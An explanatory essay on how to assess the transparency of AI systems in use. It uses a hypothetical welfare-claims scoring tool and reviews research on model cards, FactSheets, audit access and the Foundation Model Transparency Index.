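# Assessing the transparency of AI systems in use: intended use, documentation and human oversight

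## Why a transparent model does not make a transparent system

Transparency in artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which the people who need information about an AI system receive it in a form they can use. Who those people are depends on the system. A hospital considering a diagnostic tool needs to know which patients the maker tested it on. The doctor using the tool needs to know when to distrust it, and the patient may want to know that it was used. *Evaluating Transparency in the Development of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Karanxha and Ofem, 2025) reports that over 94 per cent of AI ethics guidelines include transparency or the related idea of explainability, but that few of them offer any means of assessing it.

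Part of the trouble is that people use the word "transparency" to mean different things. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* (Mei, Saxon and colleagues, 2023) collects seven definitions from different fields. For some writers, transparency means telling consumers how a company collects their data. For others, it means publishing enough detail for a stranger to reproduce a result. People who hold different definitions misunderstand one another. Whether people can use the information also matters as much as the information itself. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) borrows a distinction from earlier research on government between nominal transparency, where an organisation merely releases information, and effective transparency, where outsiders can understand and use it.

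Explainability is narrower than transparency and concerns why a model gave a particular output. The model is the component that turns inputs, such as a person's file, into outputs, such as a risk score. Some models are simple enough to read directly. For others, researchers use techniques such as SHAP and LIME, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result. Karanxha and Ofem found that the research they reviewed often conflates explainability with transparency.

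A model affects people only as part of a socio-technical system, which consists of the model and the software, people, rules and organisations through which it has its effects. These organisations typically include a provider, which builds the AI system or puts it on the market, and a deployer, which uses it in its own work. A hospital is a deployer if it buys a diagnostic tool, and both provider and deployer if it builds its own.

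### One score, used two ways

Suppose a welfare office buys a tool to predict which benefit claims contain an error. The model adds up points: 30 for a recent change in income, 25 for an address that appears on another claim, 20 for a missing document, 15 for a claim less than six months old, and 10 for an earlier overpayment. The score runs from 0 to 100, and anyone can check it by hand. A claimant with a new job, a shared address and a missing payslip scores 75 and can see how many points each factor added.

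In the first year, a caseworker uses the score as advice. The caseworker sees it next to the file, telephones the claimant if something looks odd, and decides whether to open a review. The office's leaflet describes this process and explains how to object. In the second year, the office is short of staff and connects the score to its payment software, which suspends payment on any claim that scores 70 or more until the claimant proves the claim correct. The office leaves the leaflet unchanged, and the provider's manual still describes a tool that helps trained caseworkers decide. A supervisor receives a weekly list of suspended claims but cannot restart payments.

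The model is identical in both years. The claimant who scores 75 still gets a complete and correct explanation of that score, but cannot find out that the cutoff is 70, who set it, whether a person looked at the case, or whom to ask for a reversal.

The performance figures also remain true, but they are misleading. Suppose 1,000 claims a year score 70 or more, and 600 of them contain an error. The provider can truthfully report that 60 per cent of the claims the tool flags contain an error. While the score was advice, the other 400 claimants got a phone call, provided the caseworkers did their job. Now those 400 households lose their income until they prove their claims.

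Automation alone does not make the second arrangement opaque. The office could have published the threshold, the reasons for it and a route of appeal. The advisory arrangement would be opaque if nobody outside the office could tell whether the caseworkers read the files or just accepted the number.

### Why researchers look beyond the model

The general argument comes from research on fairness. Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a set of inputs and outputs and to ignore what surrounds it. This habit, called abstraction, makes software reusable. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) examined what researchers who want fair machine learning miss when they define the system too narrowly. In what they call the algorithmic frame, a researcher asks only how well the model captures the relation between data and labels. The data frame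 adds the inputs and outputs themselves, so the researcher can ask whether the labels are biased. The sociotechnical frame also includes the decisions of people and institutions.

Selbst and colleagues' main example is the risk score that courts give to judges who must decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The maker of such a tool might guarantee that, at certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some figure. The guarantee depends on judges following the score. A judge who follows it only some of the time is in effect applying different thresholds, and the real guarantee may be much weaker. If the judge also departs from the score more readily for some kinds of case than for others, there may be no guarantee left. The court decides on release, bail or detention, and the score is only one input to that decision. Selbst and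 colleagues call leaving the judge out of the analysis the Framing Trap.

"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes four more traps, two of which matter here. The Portability Trap is assuming that a tool designed for one setting will work the same way in another; even two court jurisdictions may differ too much for that. The Ripple Effect Trap is overlooking how a new tool changes the people who work with it. Judges may defer to a score because it looks rigorous or resent it as a private company's intrusion, and their response may change as they get used to it.

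This conceptual argument is about fairness, but it also applies to transparency because a published statement about a system resembles the guarantee in the court example. The statement is true of a particular arrangement of people and software, and a reader who does not know which arrangement is in place cannot tell how far to rely on the statement. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024) similarly argues that whether interpretable models bring the benefits people hope for, such as better decisions or more trust, depends on the decision process around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the reasoning to the companies that build the most capable models. It warns of "abstraction errors", in which an assessor examines one component and draws conclusions about the risk posed by the whole organisation.

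Transparency has limits even when it covers the whole system. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) lists ten limits of transparency as an ideal and disputes its underlying assumption, that anyone who can see a system can know how it works and govern it. Engineers with full access to image-recognition software have been unable to find where in it an offensive error arose. An organisation required to open its records can release so many that nobody finds the relevant one. Disclosure may expose a bad practice to people who have no power to stop it, and it goes out of date when the system changes. Ananny and Crawford prefer to look across a system, at the relations between its people and its software, rather than inside any one part.

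Several of these limits apply equally to documents about whole systems. A welfare office can overwhelm a claimant with policy papers as easily as a developer can with code. The article therefore gives reason to look beyond the model, and also to ask whether the readers of any disclosure understood it and could act on it. Murray-Rust and colleagues make the same complaint about AI in public services, where they say most work on explanation is hard for lay people to follow, covers only the model's inner workings and offers no way to change a decision.

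### The case for the model

Assessors still need some access to the model, because many claims about a system are claims about its model and cannot be checked otherwise. If the welfare office replaced its points with a neural network trained on old cases and stated that the new score does not disadvantage migrants, an assessor could not check that claim even by reading every leaflet and interviewing every caseworker.

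Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that even being able to query a model is not enough to audit it rigorously. An auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, so unusual failures go undetected. A model may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the flaw. Mei and colleagues add that experts themselves often do not know how a complex model gets from input to output, in which case they may need explanation techniques before they can describe the system honestly.

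Broad assessments also tend to become vague. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), a thesis on the evaluation of generative AI, says that the word "sociotechnical" has become fashionable and that people who use it often dilute its original meaning. When an assessment covers everything around the model, the assessor can always find more to describe, and may finish without applying any test that the system could fail. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a survey of methods for the Center for Democracy & Technology, reports that tests against a defined metric or requirement can be especially effective at prompting action, but advises against pursuing them at the expense of broader inquiry.

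Selbst and colleagues favour a wide view of the system, but they accept that a boundary around every person and thing that touches a model would lose the benefits of abstraction. They recommend a boundary that includes at least one technical and one social element. *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues, 2025) also takes a wide view, but argues that abstraction is unavoidable in any large organisation, because each worker passes on only what the next one needs. It finds fault with abstraction that leaves out a detail that turns out to be critical. The paper traces such omissions through the tender for a recommender system in a public employment service, and looks for them at four levels: the algorithm, daily operations, the organisation and the institutions around it.

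The two positions agree more than they seem to. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see documents and deployment details as well as the inside of the model. An assessor needs knowledge of the model to check some statements, such as the one about migrants, but it doesn't help with others, such as the leaflet's account of who decides. An assessor can guard against vagueness by choosing a few specific things to examine in advance.

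### Where the missing information belongs

In November 2025, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 12792, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems*. This voluntary standard classifies the kinds of information that someone might need about an AI system. The final draft, which the two organizations put to a vote in June 2025, defines transparency as stakeholders receiving relevant information about a system and divides that information into four levels.

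| Level | What it covers | Examples of items |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The society and environment around the system | Labour practices, consumer needs, environmental disclosures |
| System | The AI system as a whole and the organisation's processes for it | Governance, risk management, intended purposes, functional limitations, precluded uses, human factors, logging |
| Model | The system's internal functioning | Technical characteristics, data used, functional correctness |
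| Dataset | Datasets as items in their own right | Provenance, biases and limitations, maintenance |

Everything that went wrong in the welfare office belongs at the system level, which covers intended purposes, precluded uses (those the system is not for), human factors and governance. The office could have completed every model and dataset entry for its points score without mentioning that the score stops payments.

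A taxonomy gives an assessor headings, but it does not establish whether an entry is true or whether anyone acts on it. In *BS EN ISO/IEC 12792*, a post for the British standards body BSI about an earlier draft, Serwano presented the taxonomy as a starting point for further work, not a detailed analysis of transparency.

### Three things to assess and four questions to ask

Three matters at the system level lend themselves to assessment: intended use, documentation and human oversight.

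A system's intended use is what its maker says the system is for, who it is for and under what conditions it should be used. EU law calls this the "intended purpose". It matters because accuracy figures and safety warnings apply to a particular way of using the system. The welfare tool was intended to help trained caseworkers, and the office abandoned that use without telling anyone.

This statement and most others reach the people who need them through documentation. Documentation quality is how complete, accurate, current and usable a system's documents are for a given reader, so the same manual can be good for an engineer and useless to a claimant. The documents include manuals, leaflets, model cards and system cards. A model card is a short, structured description of a model's uses, data, performance and limits. A system card is a longer report, usually by a large AI developer, on a released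 model or product, its tests and its safeguards.

Human oversight is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening when it goes wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, stress that an organisation has to give named people this job and train them for it. Those people need enough understanding to recognise a problem and enough control to act on it. If they are responsible but lack the power to prevent harm, like the supervisor with the weekly list, the system only appears to be under human control.

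Even a supervisor with real power may not use it, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should question it. The override rate, the share of a system's outputs that reviewers change, is a rough measure of what reviewers do, but it is hard to interpret on its own. A rate near zero may mean that the system is excellent or that reviewers are not checking its outputs carefully.

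For each of the intended use, the documents and the oversight, an assessor can ask whether the statement exists, whether it is adequate for its reader, whether it is true of the system as used, and whether it changes what people do.

In the second year, the provider's manual stated the welfare tool's intended use. The statement was adequate for a caseworker but less so for a claimant, who never saw the manual. It misdescribed how the system was used, since no caseworker decided anything. It also did not change anyone's conduct, and the office connected the score to the payment software anyway. An assessor who read only the manual would have reported no problems.

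Adequacy and truth correspond roughly to Mei and colleagues' requirements that good information suit the user and be honest. The question about effect draws on Murray-Rust and colleagues' demand that understanding have some practical result. Any combination of answers to these questions is possible. For example, a statement can be accurate but unreadable, or clear but false. A supervisor may also catch errors every day in a job that no document mentions, so the lack of a statement does not show a lack of effective oversight.

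### Instruments and access

Karanxha and Ofem counted the methods that researchers have proposed or applied for evaluating transparency. They narrowed over 59,000 search results to 28 peer-reviewed studies from January 2019 to July 2025. Nine of the studies relied mainly on checklists, five on scenario-based expert review, four on the output of explanation techniques and four on surveys. Three built composite indices, two used weighted scores and one used a rating scale.

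A checklist is a set of fixed questions, often with yes-or-no answers. Many follow ALTAI, an assessment list that grew out of the EU's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI. Checklists work across many fields, but few of those in the review had graded scores, and a tick mostly shows that something exists. A scoring index turns the answers into a number so that readers can compare systems or years. The Visibility Index Score, one of the scoring methods in the review, rates documentation on its quantity, freshness and accuracy, but it still depends on the reviewer's judgement.

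In a scenario review, a group of experts works through what a system would do in a given situation and who would bear the consequences. Z-Inspection, one such method, has a final phase in which unresolved problems lead to improvements. Because it produces no score, its results are hard to compare. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (2026) partly addresses this with a repeatable procedure for turning real uses into test scenarios. The procedure is a response to the fact that many evaluations still focus on the technical side of systems that people use in social settings.

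An audit is a systematic examination of a system against criteria the auditor sets beforehand. The count has no separate class for audits, and Karanxha and Ofem file SMACTR, an internal-audit procedure, under checklists. In a conformity assessment, a maker shows before sale that a product meets legal requirements. Bogen notes that insiders have the most direct access to a system, but that an assessor needs full independence to choose the questions and report the findings without constraint.

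The 28 studies are weakest in the areas where the welfare office failed. Only six involved stakeholders in the method, and most made only one assessment. Communication with users and affected people was the least developed part. A method with these gaps provides little evidence of whether a document suits its reader, and even less of whether anyone behaves differently because of it. The count includes only academic papers in English, not reports by companies or regulators, so it is a better guide to what researchers publish than to what assessors do.

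What an assessor can find out also depends on their access to the system. Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. With black-box access, an assessor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities behind an output. White-box access covers everything inside the model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and lets the assessor train it further to look for behaviour that might be hidden. Outside-the-box access covers the system's development and deployment, including code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results.

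Researchers disagree about how much access an auditor should have. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sets out the case for black-box access as a minimum, because it balances effective auditing against trade secrets and data privacy, and offers a framework for deciding when an auditor needs more. Casper and colleagues consider black-box access alone too weak for a rigorous audit. Their argument is stronger for a claim like the one about migrants, since a model can pass a test on its outputs and still be biased internally. But under either position, an audit that dealt only with the provider would not expose the welfare office, because the deployer holds the evidence, which is in the settings of the payment software and the supervisor's inbox.

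| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Access the assessor needs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the statement exist? | The documents, checked against a list of what they should contain | Public documents, and any that only customers receive |
| Is it adequate for its reader? | Trials with the people for whom the document is meant | The documents and a sample of those readers |
| Is it true of the system as used? | Tests of the model; logs, settings and interviews at the place of use | The model, at a depth that suits the claim, and the deployer's records |
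| Does it change what people do? | Decisions before and after, override rates, complaints and their outcomes | The deployer's records over a period of time |

An assessor with limited access has to rely on claims they cannot verify. Brundage and colleagues grade audits of the leading AI developers on four levels, based partly on how much the auditors rely on such claims. At the lowest level, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception, but the top two levels were not yet feasible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues do not think publication can replace these audits, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expertise to interpret.

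They also want every finding to include the conditions under which it stops being valid, because a change in the software or in users' behaviour can make an accurate conclusion misleading within days or weeks. An audit of the welfare office in its first year could have been entirely accurate, but it would have stopped being valid the day the office connected the score to the payment software.

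## Model cards and how their quality is measured

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed the model card, a document of one or two pages about a trained model. It was meant to resemble the datasheets that makers of electronic components already supplied, which gave test results under different conditions. Developers at the time released trained models with little information about their purpose or weaknesses, and people often discovered serious errors only once a model was in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face-recognition systems failed to detect her face, and later showed with other researchers that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women.

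### What goes on a card

The proposed card has nine sections. The first gives model details, such as the developer, version, date and licence, and the second states the intended use. The next four cover the factors that might affect performance (groups of people, types of camera, lighting), the metrics, the evaluation data and the training data. The seventh gives the results, which the developer should break down by each factor and by combinations of factors, such as age and sex together, because an average can hide errors in one subgroup. The last two cover ethical considerations and caveats.

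The intended-use section has three fields: primary uses, primary users and out-of-scope uses. The developer uses the third to list tasks that people might try to use the model for but shouldn't. Mitchell and colleagues took this idea from warning labels on food and toys, and they give the example "not for use on text examples shorter than 100 tokens" (a token is a word or part of one).

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" also includes two full cards as examples. One covers a model that detects smiles in photographs. The model is meant for uses such as finding cheerful pictures in an album, and the card rules out detecting emotion because the people who labelled the training photographs judged only what a face looked like. The other covers a model that scores how toxic an online comment will seem to readers. Its card recommends the model for supporting human moderators and rules out fully automated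 moderation. This restricts the system around the model, and the welfare office ignored the same kind of limit when it let a score stop payments.

The toxicity card gives results for two versions of the model. Version 1 performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better, so a card for one version would mislead users of the other. Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty. They doubted that cards could soon be standardised enough to prevent misleading ones, and recommended outside audits alongside cards.

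The format has since spread beyond research. Large AI developers publish longer documents called system cards, and a US rule on health software is known as the "model card" rule.

### What developers fill in

Most published cards are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 models on the site on 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43 per cent, had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads. Software identified the sections in each card by searching for keywords, so a mention of CO2, for example, counted as a section on environmental impact.

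| Section | Share of all 32,111 cards | Share of cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had made the model. Fewer than one in five wrote anything the software recognised as a limitation. Among cards with a section on uses, 58.2 per cent described the task the model was built for, and 8.1 per cent mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses. Model-building tools had automatically written 542 of the 639 environmental sections, so even this small number overstates the attention developers paid to the subject.

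Keyword counts can cover tens of thousands of model cards, but they show only whether certain words appear. A useless sentence about limitations counts as much as a careful page, and a limitation described in unusual words may not count at all.

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) examined far fewer cards in much more detail. They compared ten cards with a list of 43 requirements they had grouped under reliability, transparency, empowerment and beneficence. They had compiled the list from 26 guidelines on ethics and AI, three documentation frameworks and three earlier studies of model cards. Five of the ten cards were chosen at random from 22 that the earlier studies had praised, and five came from models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

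Nearly all the cards stated intended uses, but fewer discussed limitations or inappropriate uses. The five praised cards together touched on 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending cards together touched on 11. No card explained how a person could influence or override the model's predictions, although several of the guidelines call for this. Some of the shortfall comes from the format, because the original model card proposal covers only 20 of the requirements. Developers who release a model for anyone to download also may not know who will supervise it.

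Ten cards is a small sample, but two larger studies found the same gap. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) graded 100 Hugging Face cards and found out-of-scope uses in roughly 60 per cent of them, and technical matters such as the model's architecture in over 90 per cent. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, worked with 48 cards, all of which gave a primary intended use. Nineteen gave no out-of-scope uses, and 45 gave no decision threshold, the cutoff at which a score leads to a decision. These cards were unusually good, because Toma and colleagues picked them from the 1,000 most popular models and required at least 1,000 words of description.

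Ordinary model cards contain less information. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) tested how well software could compile an inventory of a model's components and documents from its Hugging Face page. For models that other developers had visibly reused, the software filled on average only 19.5 per cent of the fields that depend on the model card.

### Quality beyond presence

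Researchers at IBM have tried to measure what these counts miss, using FactSheets, IBM's own format for documenting AI models and systems. Each section of a FactSheet covers a topic and is called a fact. In *Towards evaluating and eliciting high-quality documentation for intelligent systems*, Piorkowski, González and colleagues (2020) proposed nine dimensions of quality, which they took from research on software manuals and from the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for good conversation, such as being relevant and avoiding ambiguity.

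| Dimension | What a rater asks about a section |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Is any necessary information missing? |
| Conciseness | Does it contain only what it needs? |
| Relevance | Does it answer the question it is under? |
| Supporting evidence | Do claims that need evidence have enough? |
| Vocabulary choice | Do the words suit the intended reader? |
| Clarity | Is anything ambiguous or incomprehensible? |
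| Structure | Does the information come in a logical order? |
| Representation | Does the form, such as text or a graph, suit the content? |
| Navigability | Can the reader easily find what they want? |

Thirty-five people who had built models tested the dimensions. Each read three to five sections from one of six FactSheets and rated them on a four-point scale from "very poor" to "very good". The researchers converted the ratings to scores between −2 and 2. A section on training data for an object detector scored at least 1.5 on every dimension. The sections on conditions in which a model performs poorly scored lower. In the FactSheet for a breast cancer detector, that section averaged 1.3 for relevance but −0.7 for completeness and −1.0 for supporting evidence. The equivalent section for a text classifier scored −1.4 for evidence, although a keyword count would have recorded both sections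 as present.

Only three to six people rated each of these sections, and they sometimes disagreed sharply. Piorkowski and colleagues suggest using such disagreements to decide which readers to question further, which seems sensible because a section can be clear to one reader and unclear to another. Most raters found every dimension useful, although 16 of the 35 saw no use for navigability in judging a single section.

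None of the nine dimensions directly measures whether a section is true. The supporting evidence dimension comes closest, but a writer can cite evidence for a false claim. Some raters proposed adding correctness and "faithfulness", meaning whether a reader can trust the information, as dimensions.

The same researchers then tested ways to help people write better sections, asking 19 model builders to document a model they had recently finished. Each had 20 minutes to write one section for Carmen, an invented reader with six months' experience in data science and none with neural networks. Seven got no help, six first looked at finished FactSheets, and six first answered questions about what Carmen would need to know. Three experts in AI documentation rated the results and found no significant difference between the groups, though the sections written after the questions may have been slightly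 worse. With groups this small, the test could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but it provides no evidence that a few prompts will fix a document.

The experts pointed out typical faults in their comments. One writer began a statement of purpose well by explaining that the model recognises handwritten characters, but then digressed into how many people had taken part in the training. Another described a blackjack-playing model in terms too specialised for Carmen to follow.

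The dimensions apply to one section at a time. *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2024) considers how documents work as a group and over time. The 13 people who wrote it included Mitchell and one of the IBM researchers. CLeAR stands for comparable, legible, actionable and robust. A reader should be able to compare the document with others, understand it and act on it, and the organisation should keep it up to date.

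Chmielinski and colleagues acknowledge that these aims conflict. A fixed format makes cards easier to compare but leaves less room for details specific to one model. A compliance officer may want the licence and the origin of the data, while a person affected by the model wants to know whether it is biased, and a document that served both might be too long for either. Keeping documents current also takes staff time away from other work. The framework has no formula for settling these conflicts, so two assessors using it could reach different verdicts on the same card.

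### One card, two scores

Suppose the provider of the welfare tool publishes the short card below, and a manager at a welfare office reads it to decide how to use the tool. An assessor first checks whether each field contains any text. The assessor then gives one mark each for completeness, clarity and supporting evidence, omitting the evidence mark where the field contains no claim that needs it.

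| Field | Text on the card | Present | Complete | Clear | Evidence | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model details | Claim score, version 2: a points total from 0 to 100. Contact the support desk with questions. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | 2 of 2 |
| Intended use | Helps trained caseworkers decide which benefit claims to review. | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not needed | 2 of 2 |
| Out-of-scope uses | Not for inappropriate use. | Yes | No | No | Not needed | 0 of 2 |
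| Factors | Accuracy may vary between groups of claimants. | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| Results | 60 per cent of flagged claims contain an error. | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| Ethical considerations | Fairness is central to our work. | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 of 3 |
| Caveats | Use professional judgement. | Yes | No | Yes | Not needed | 1 of 2 |
| **Total** | | **7 of 7** | | | | **8 of 17** |

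The card gets 100 per cent for presence and 47 per cent for quality. The results field loses marks because it omits the score at which the tool flags a claim, the number of errors the tool misses and a description of the test. The out-of-scope field gets no marks because a manager cannot tell from it which uses are inappropriate.

The provider could replace that entry with "Do not use the score to stop or delay a payment unless a caseworker has reviewed the claim." The presence score would stay at 7 of 7, and the quality score would rise by two marks to 10 of 17. Two marks is too small an increase for this change, because the manager needs this sentence most. An assessor could give the field more weight, but would have to justify the choice.

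Neither score measures whether the card accurately describes how the system is used. The intended-use field would get full marks even in the office's second year, when caseworkers made no decisions.

### Whether cards change what people do

Liang and colleagues ran one of the few experiments on this question. They chose 42 popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee, who was also a co-author, wrote a detailed card for each. The new cards averaged about 600 words and took about 40 minutes each to write. The researchers compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added, both for these models and for 92 similar models that kept their sparse cards or still had none. They estimated the effect of the new cards by subtracting the change in the second group from the change in the first.

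Liang and colleagues uploaded the cards in two batches, a week apart, in November 2022. For the first 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2 per cent, against 2.4 per cent in the comparison group, so the cards made no visible difference. For the other 16, downloads rose by 29 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 10.6 to 47.5), while the comparison group showed no significant change. They suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have masked an effect in the first batch. But the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads, and it affected the comparison models too. Downloads are also a poor measure of whether a card works, because a clear warning should persuade some readers not to use a model.

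*Improving Governance Outcomes Through AI Documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024), from the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US non-profit organisation, is the broadest review of the evidence. Winecoff and Bogen examined 37 proposed documentation methods and 21 empirical studies. They identified four ways documentation might help: informing the people who use a model, helping teams work together, prompting ethical reflection, and improving development in general. They judged the empirical support for these to be mixed.

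A more detailed version of the review for researchers, *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024), covers 22 studies. In one, practitioners who had documentation for a dataset were more likely to raise ethical concerns without prompting. Those without it often recognised similar concerns once the researcher asked, and both groups struggled to produce a concrete plan. In other studies, many practitioners only skimmed a document before arranging a meeting with the people who wrote it.

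People who download a stranger's model usually can't arrange to meet the developer. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that users of Hugging Face models respond to incomplete documentation by running their own tests, asking other users or giving up on the model. Developers and users also disagree about where to put different kinds of information, so a user may miss details that the developer included.

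The most detailed evidence from inside an organisation concerns FactSheets in health care. *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* (Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues, 2020) describes a process in which writers find out what readers need, draft a template, fill it in and test the result on those readers. In *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency*, Piorkowski, Richards and Hind (2022) followed a health-care AI organisation that used this process for three months on four models, including one that predicts the risk of dying during a hospital stay. They interviewed 16 people, ten of them readers of the two finished FactSheets.

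Talking to readers led the teams to add fields they had not thought of, such as regulatory requirements. One writer tried to save time by skipping these conversations, and the team then had to rewrite much of the document. Each writer spent 6 to 24 hours on a FactSheet. The readers rated the FactSheets highly, and nine of the ten preferred them to the documentation they had before. Several expected to need fewer meetings, and one had already copied a paragraph into a document for a client.

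Seven of the ten still wanted more information. A regulatory specialist asked for known risks and what the team had done about them, and a business analyst wanted to know what counted as a good score. The document could therefore earn high ratings but lack information most of its readers needed.

This is encouraging evidence that documents are useful when writers develop them with their readers, but weaker evidence that the documents change what people do. The evaluators had helped design the process and relied on interviews, and they did not report whether anyone changed a model or decided against using one because of a FactSheet.

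### Formality or reflection

Sceptics can argue that developers fill in model cards as a formality. Winecoff and Bogen found that organisations rarely prioritise documentation unless a regulator or client demands it, and that writing it does little to help a developer get promoted. Developers who are short of time copy text from documents about other systems or leave questions unanswered. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that some developers treat cards as marketing, because the cards they read described capabilities at length and risks only in brief disclaimers.

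Defenders reply that a card can help before anyone reads it, because the questions make its writer think. A machine-learning researcher in the health-care study said of the template, "It's forcing us to answer questions about our model". Writers said in five of their seven interviews that the process had revealed new documentation needs. When Piorkowski and colleagues asked whether it had improved documentation practices, writers gave a clear yes in only three of the seven.

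The two IBM studies may seem to conflict because their participants worked under different conditions. In the earlier experiment, questions about an imaginary reader did not improve anyone's writing. The health-care teams had weeks and could talk to actual readers, who told them what was missing. The comparison is loose, because one study measured the quality of short texts and the other collected opinions, but it suggests that contact with readers helps more than the template does. Developers who upload models for strangers have little such contact.

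The disagreement matters in practice because several tools can now write model cards automatically. A developer loses nothing by using them unless part of a card's value comes from the work of writing it. *MetaGAI* (2026) provides a large benchmark for comparing these tools, which human experts helped check.

Toma and colleagues built two of these tools. One uses a language model to rearrange an existing card under the standard headings, with instructions to add nothing. It kept a median of 93.8 per cent of the original information. But in 15 of the 48 cards it invented or exaggerated the list of intended users, typically by adding groups the developer had not named, such as businesses and educators. The researchers consider such additions easy to spot and low in risk. They are more serious for someone assessing intended use, because they change the developer's account of who the model is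 for.

The other tool writes a new card from a model's files and research papers. A panel of language models checked the 48 cards it produced against those sources and found no errors in 26. The other 22 had one to three faulty sections each. These results warrant some caution because Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the cards and was part of the panel, and the researchers did not check the panel's judgments by hand.

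The tool also left fewer out-of-scope fields blank than the developers had, 16 instead of 19. A tool like this would score well on presence and perhaps on clarity. But an entry that software infers from the files becomes a statement of intended use only when the maker checks and adopts it. Winecoff and Bogen make the related point that the reasons behind design decisions are often crucial for judging potential harms and are hard to document automatically.

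## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, image generators and many other products. Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT judge each company on the same 100 yes-or-no questions and add up the points. Using fixed questions makes companies easier to compare than they are from their model cards, because developers decide for themselves what to put on a card and often answer different questions.

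| Edition | Companies | Questions | Source of the information | Average | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | The original 100 | The researchers' own search | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | The same 100 | Reports by the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | 55 new, 36 altered, 9 unchanged | Reports by 7 companies; the researchers' search for 6 | 41 | 95 |

The researchers do not appear to have published a fourth edition by early December 2026.

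### How the researchers score a company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a year-long process based on 100 questions, called indicators. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what a company must disclose, and an example of a good answer. Thirty-four "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as training data, labour and computing power. Thirty "model" indicators cover properties such as the model's abilities, risks and release. The remaining 36 "downstream" indicators cover who uses the model after release, what the company allows and how it responds to misuse.

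For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, researchers contacted 23 companies in April 2025, and seven agreed to report on their flagship model. That is 30 per cent, down from 74 per cent in 2024, according to the index's results page. The researchers scored six more companies without a report because they considered those companies too important to leave out. The other ten declined or did not reply. One said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy.

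The seven companies had four to six weeks to answer all 100 questions, and could use the report to publish new information. For the other six, the researchers searched the companies' websites, papers, model cards and filings with regulators. An AI agent ran the same search. On average, it found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company and missed information on eight, although the researchers had to remove irrelevant results. Most of the additional information was on downstream indicators, where companies scatter information across many pages. Since experts overlooked this much after weeks of searching, an ordinary customer will probably find far less.

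Two researchers then scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Each company received its draft scores and had a week to respond. Companies clarified, corrected or added to their answers on about 19 indicators each, and the average score rose by almost ten points.

### What earns a point

A company earns the point for an indicator only if its answer meets every criterion. The indicators on acceptable use policies, which set out what customers may do with a model, range from easy to fairly demanding. For one of them, a company must disclose which uses its policy allows, allows with conditions or forbids. All 13 companies earned this point because a published list is enough.

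Another indicator covers "the methods used by the developer to enforce the acceptable use policy". In its 2024 answer, OpenAI said that human reviewers and automated classifiers look for violations, and that repeat offenders could receive a warning, a suspension or a ban. In 2025, in the system card for its o3 model, it said only that the model can refuse to call an image tool if a request may break the rules, and did not say what happens to customers who keep misusing the model. Wan and colleagues list this among the cases in which a company stopped disclosing something.

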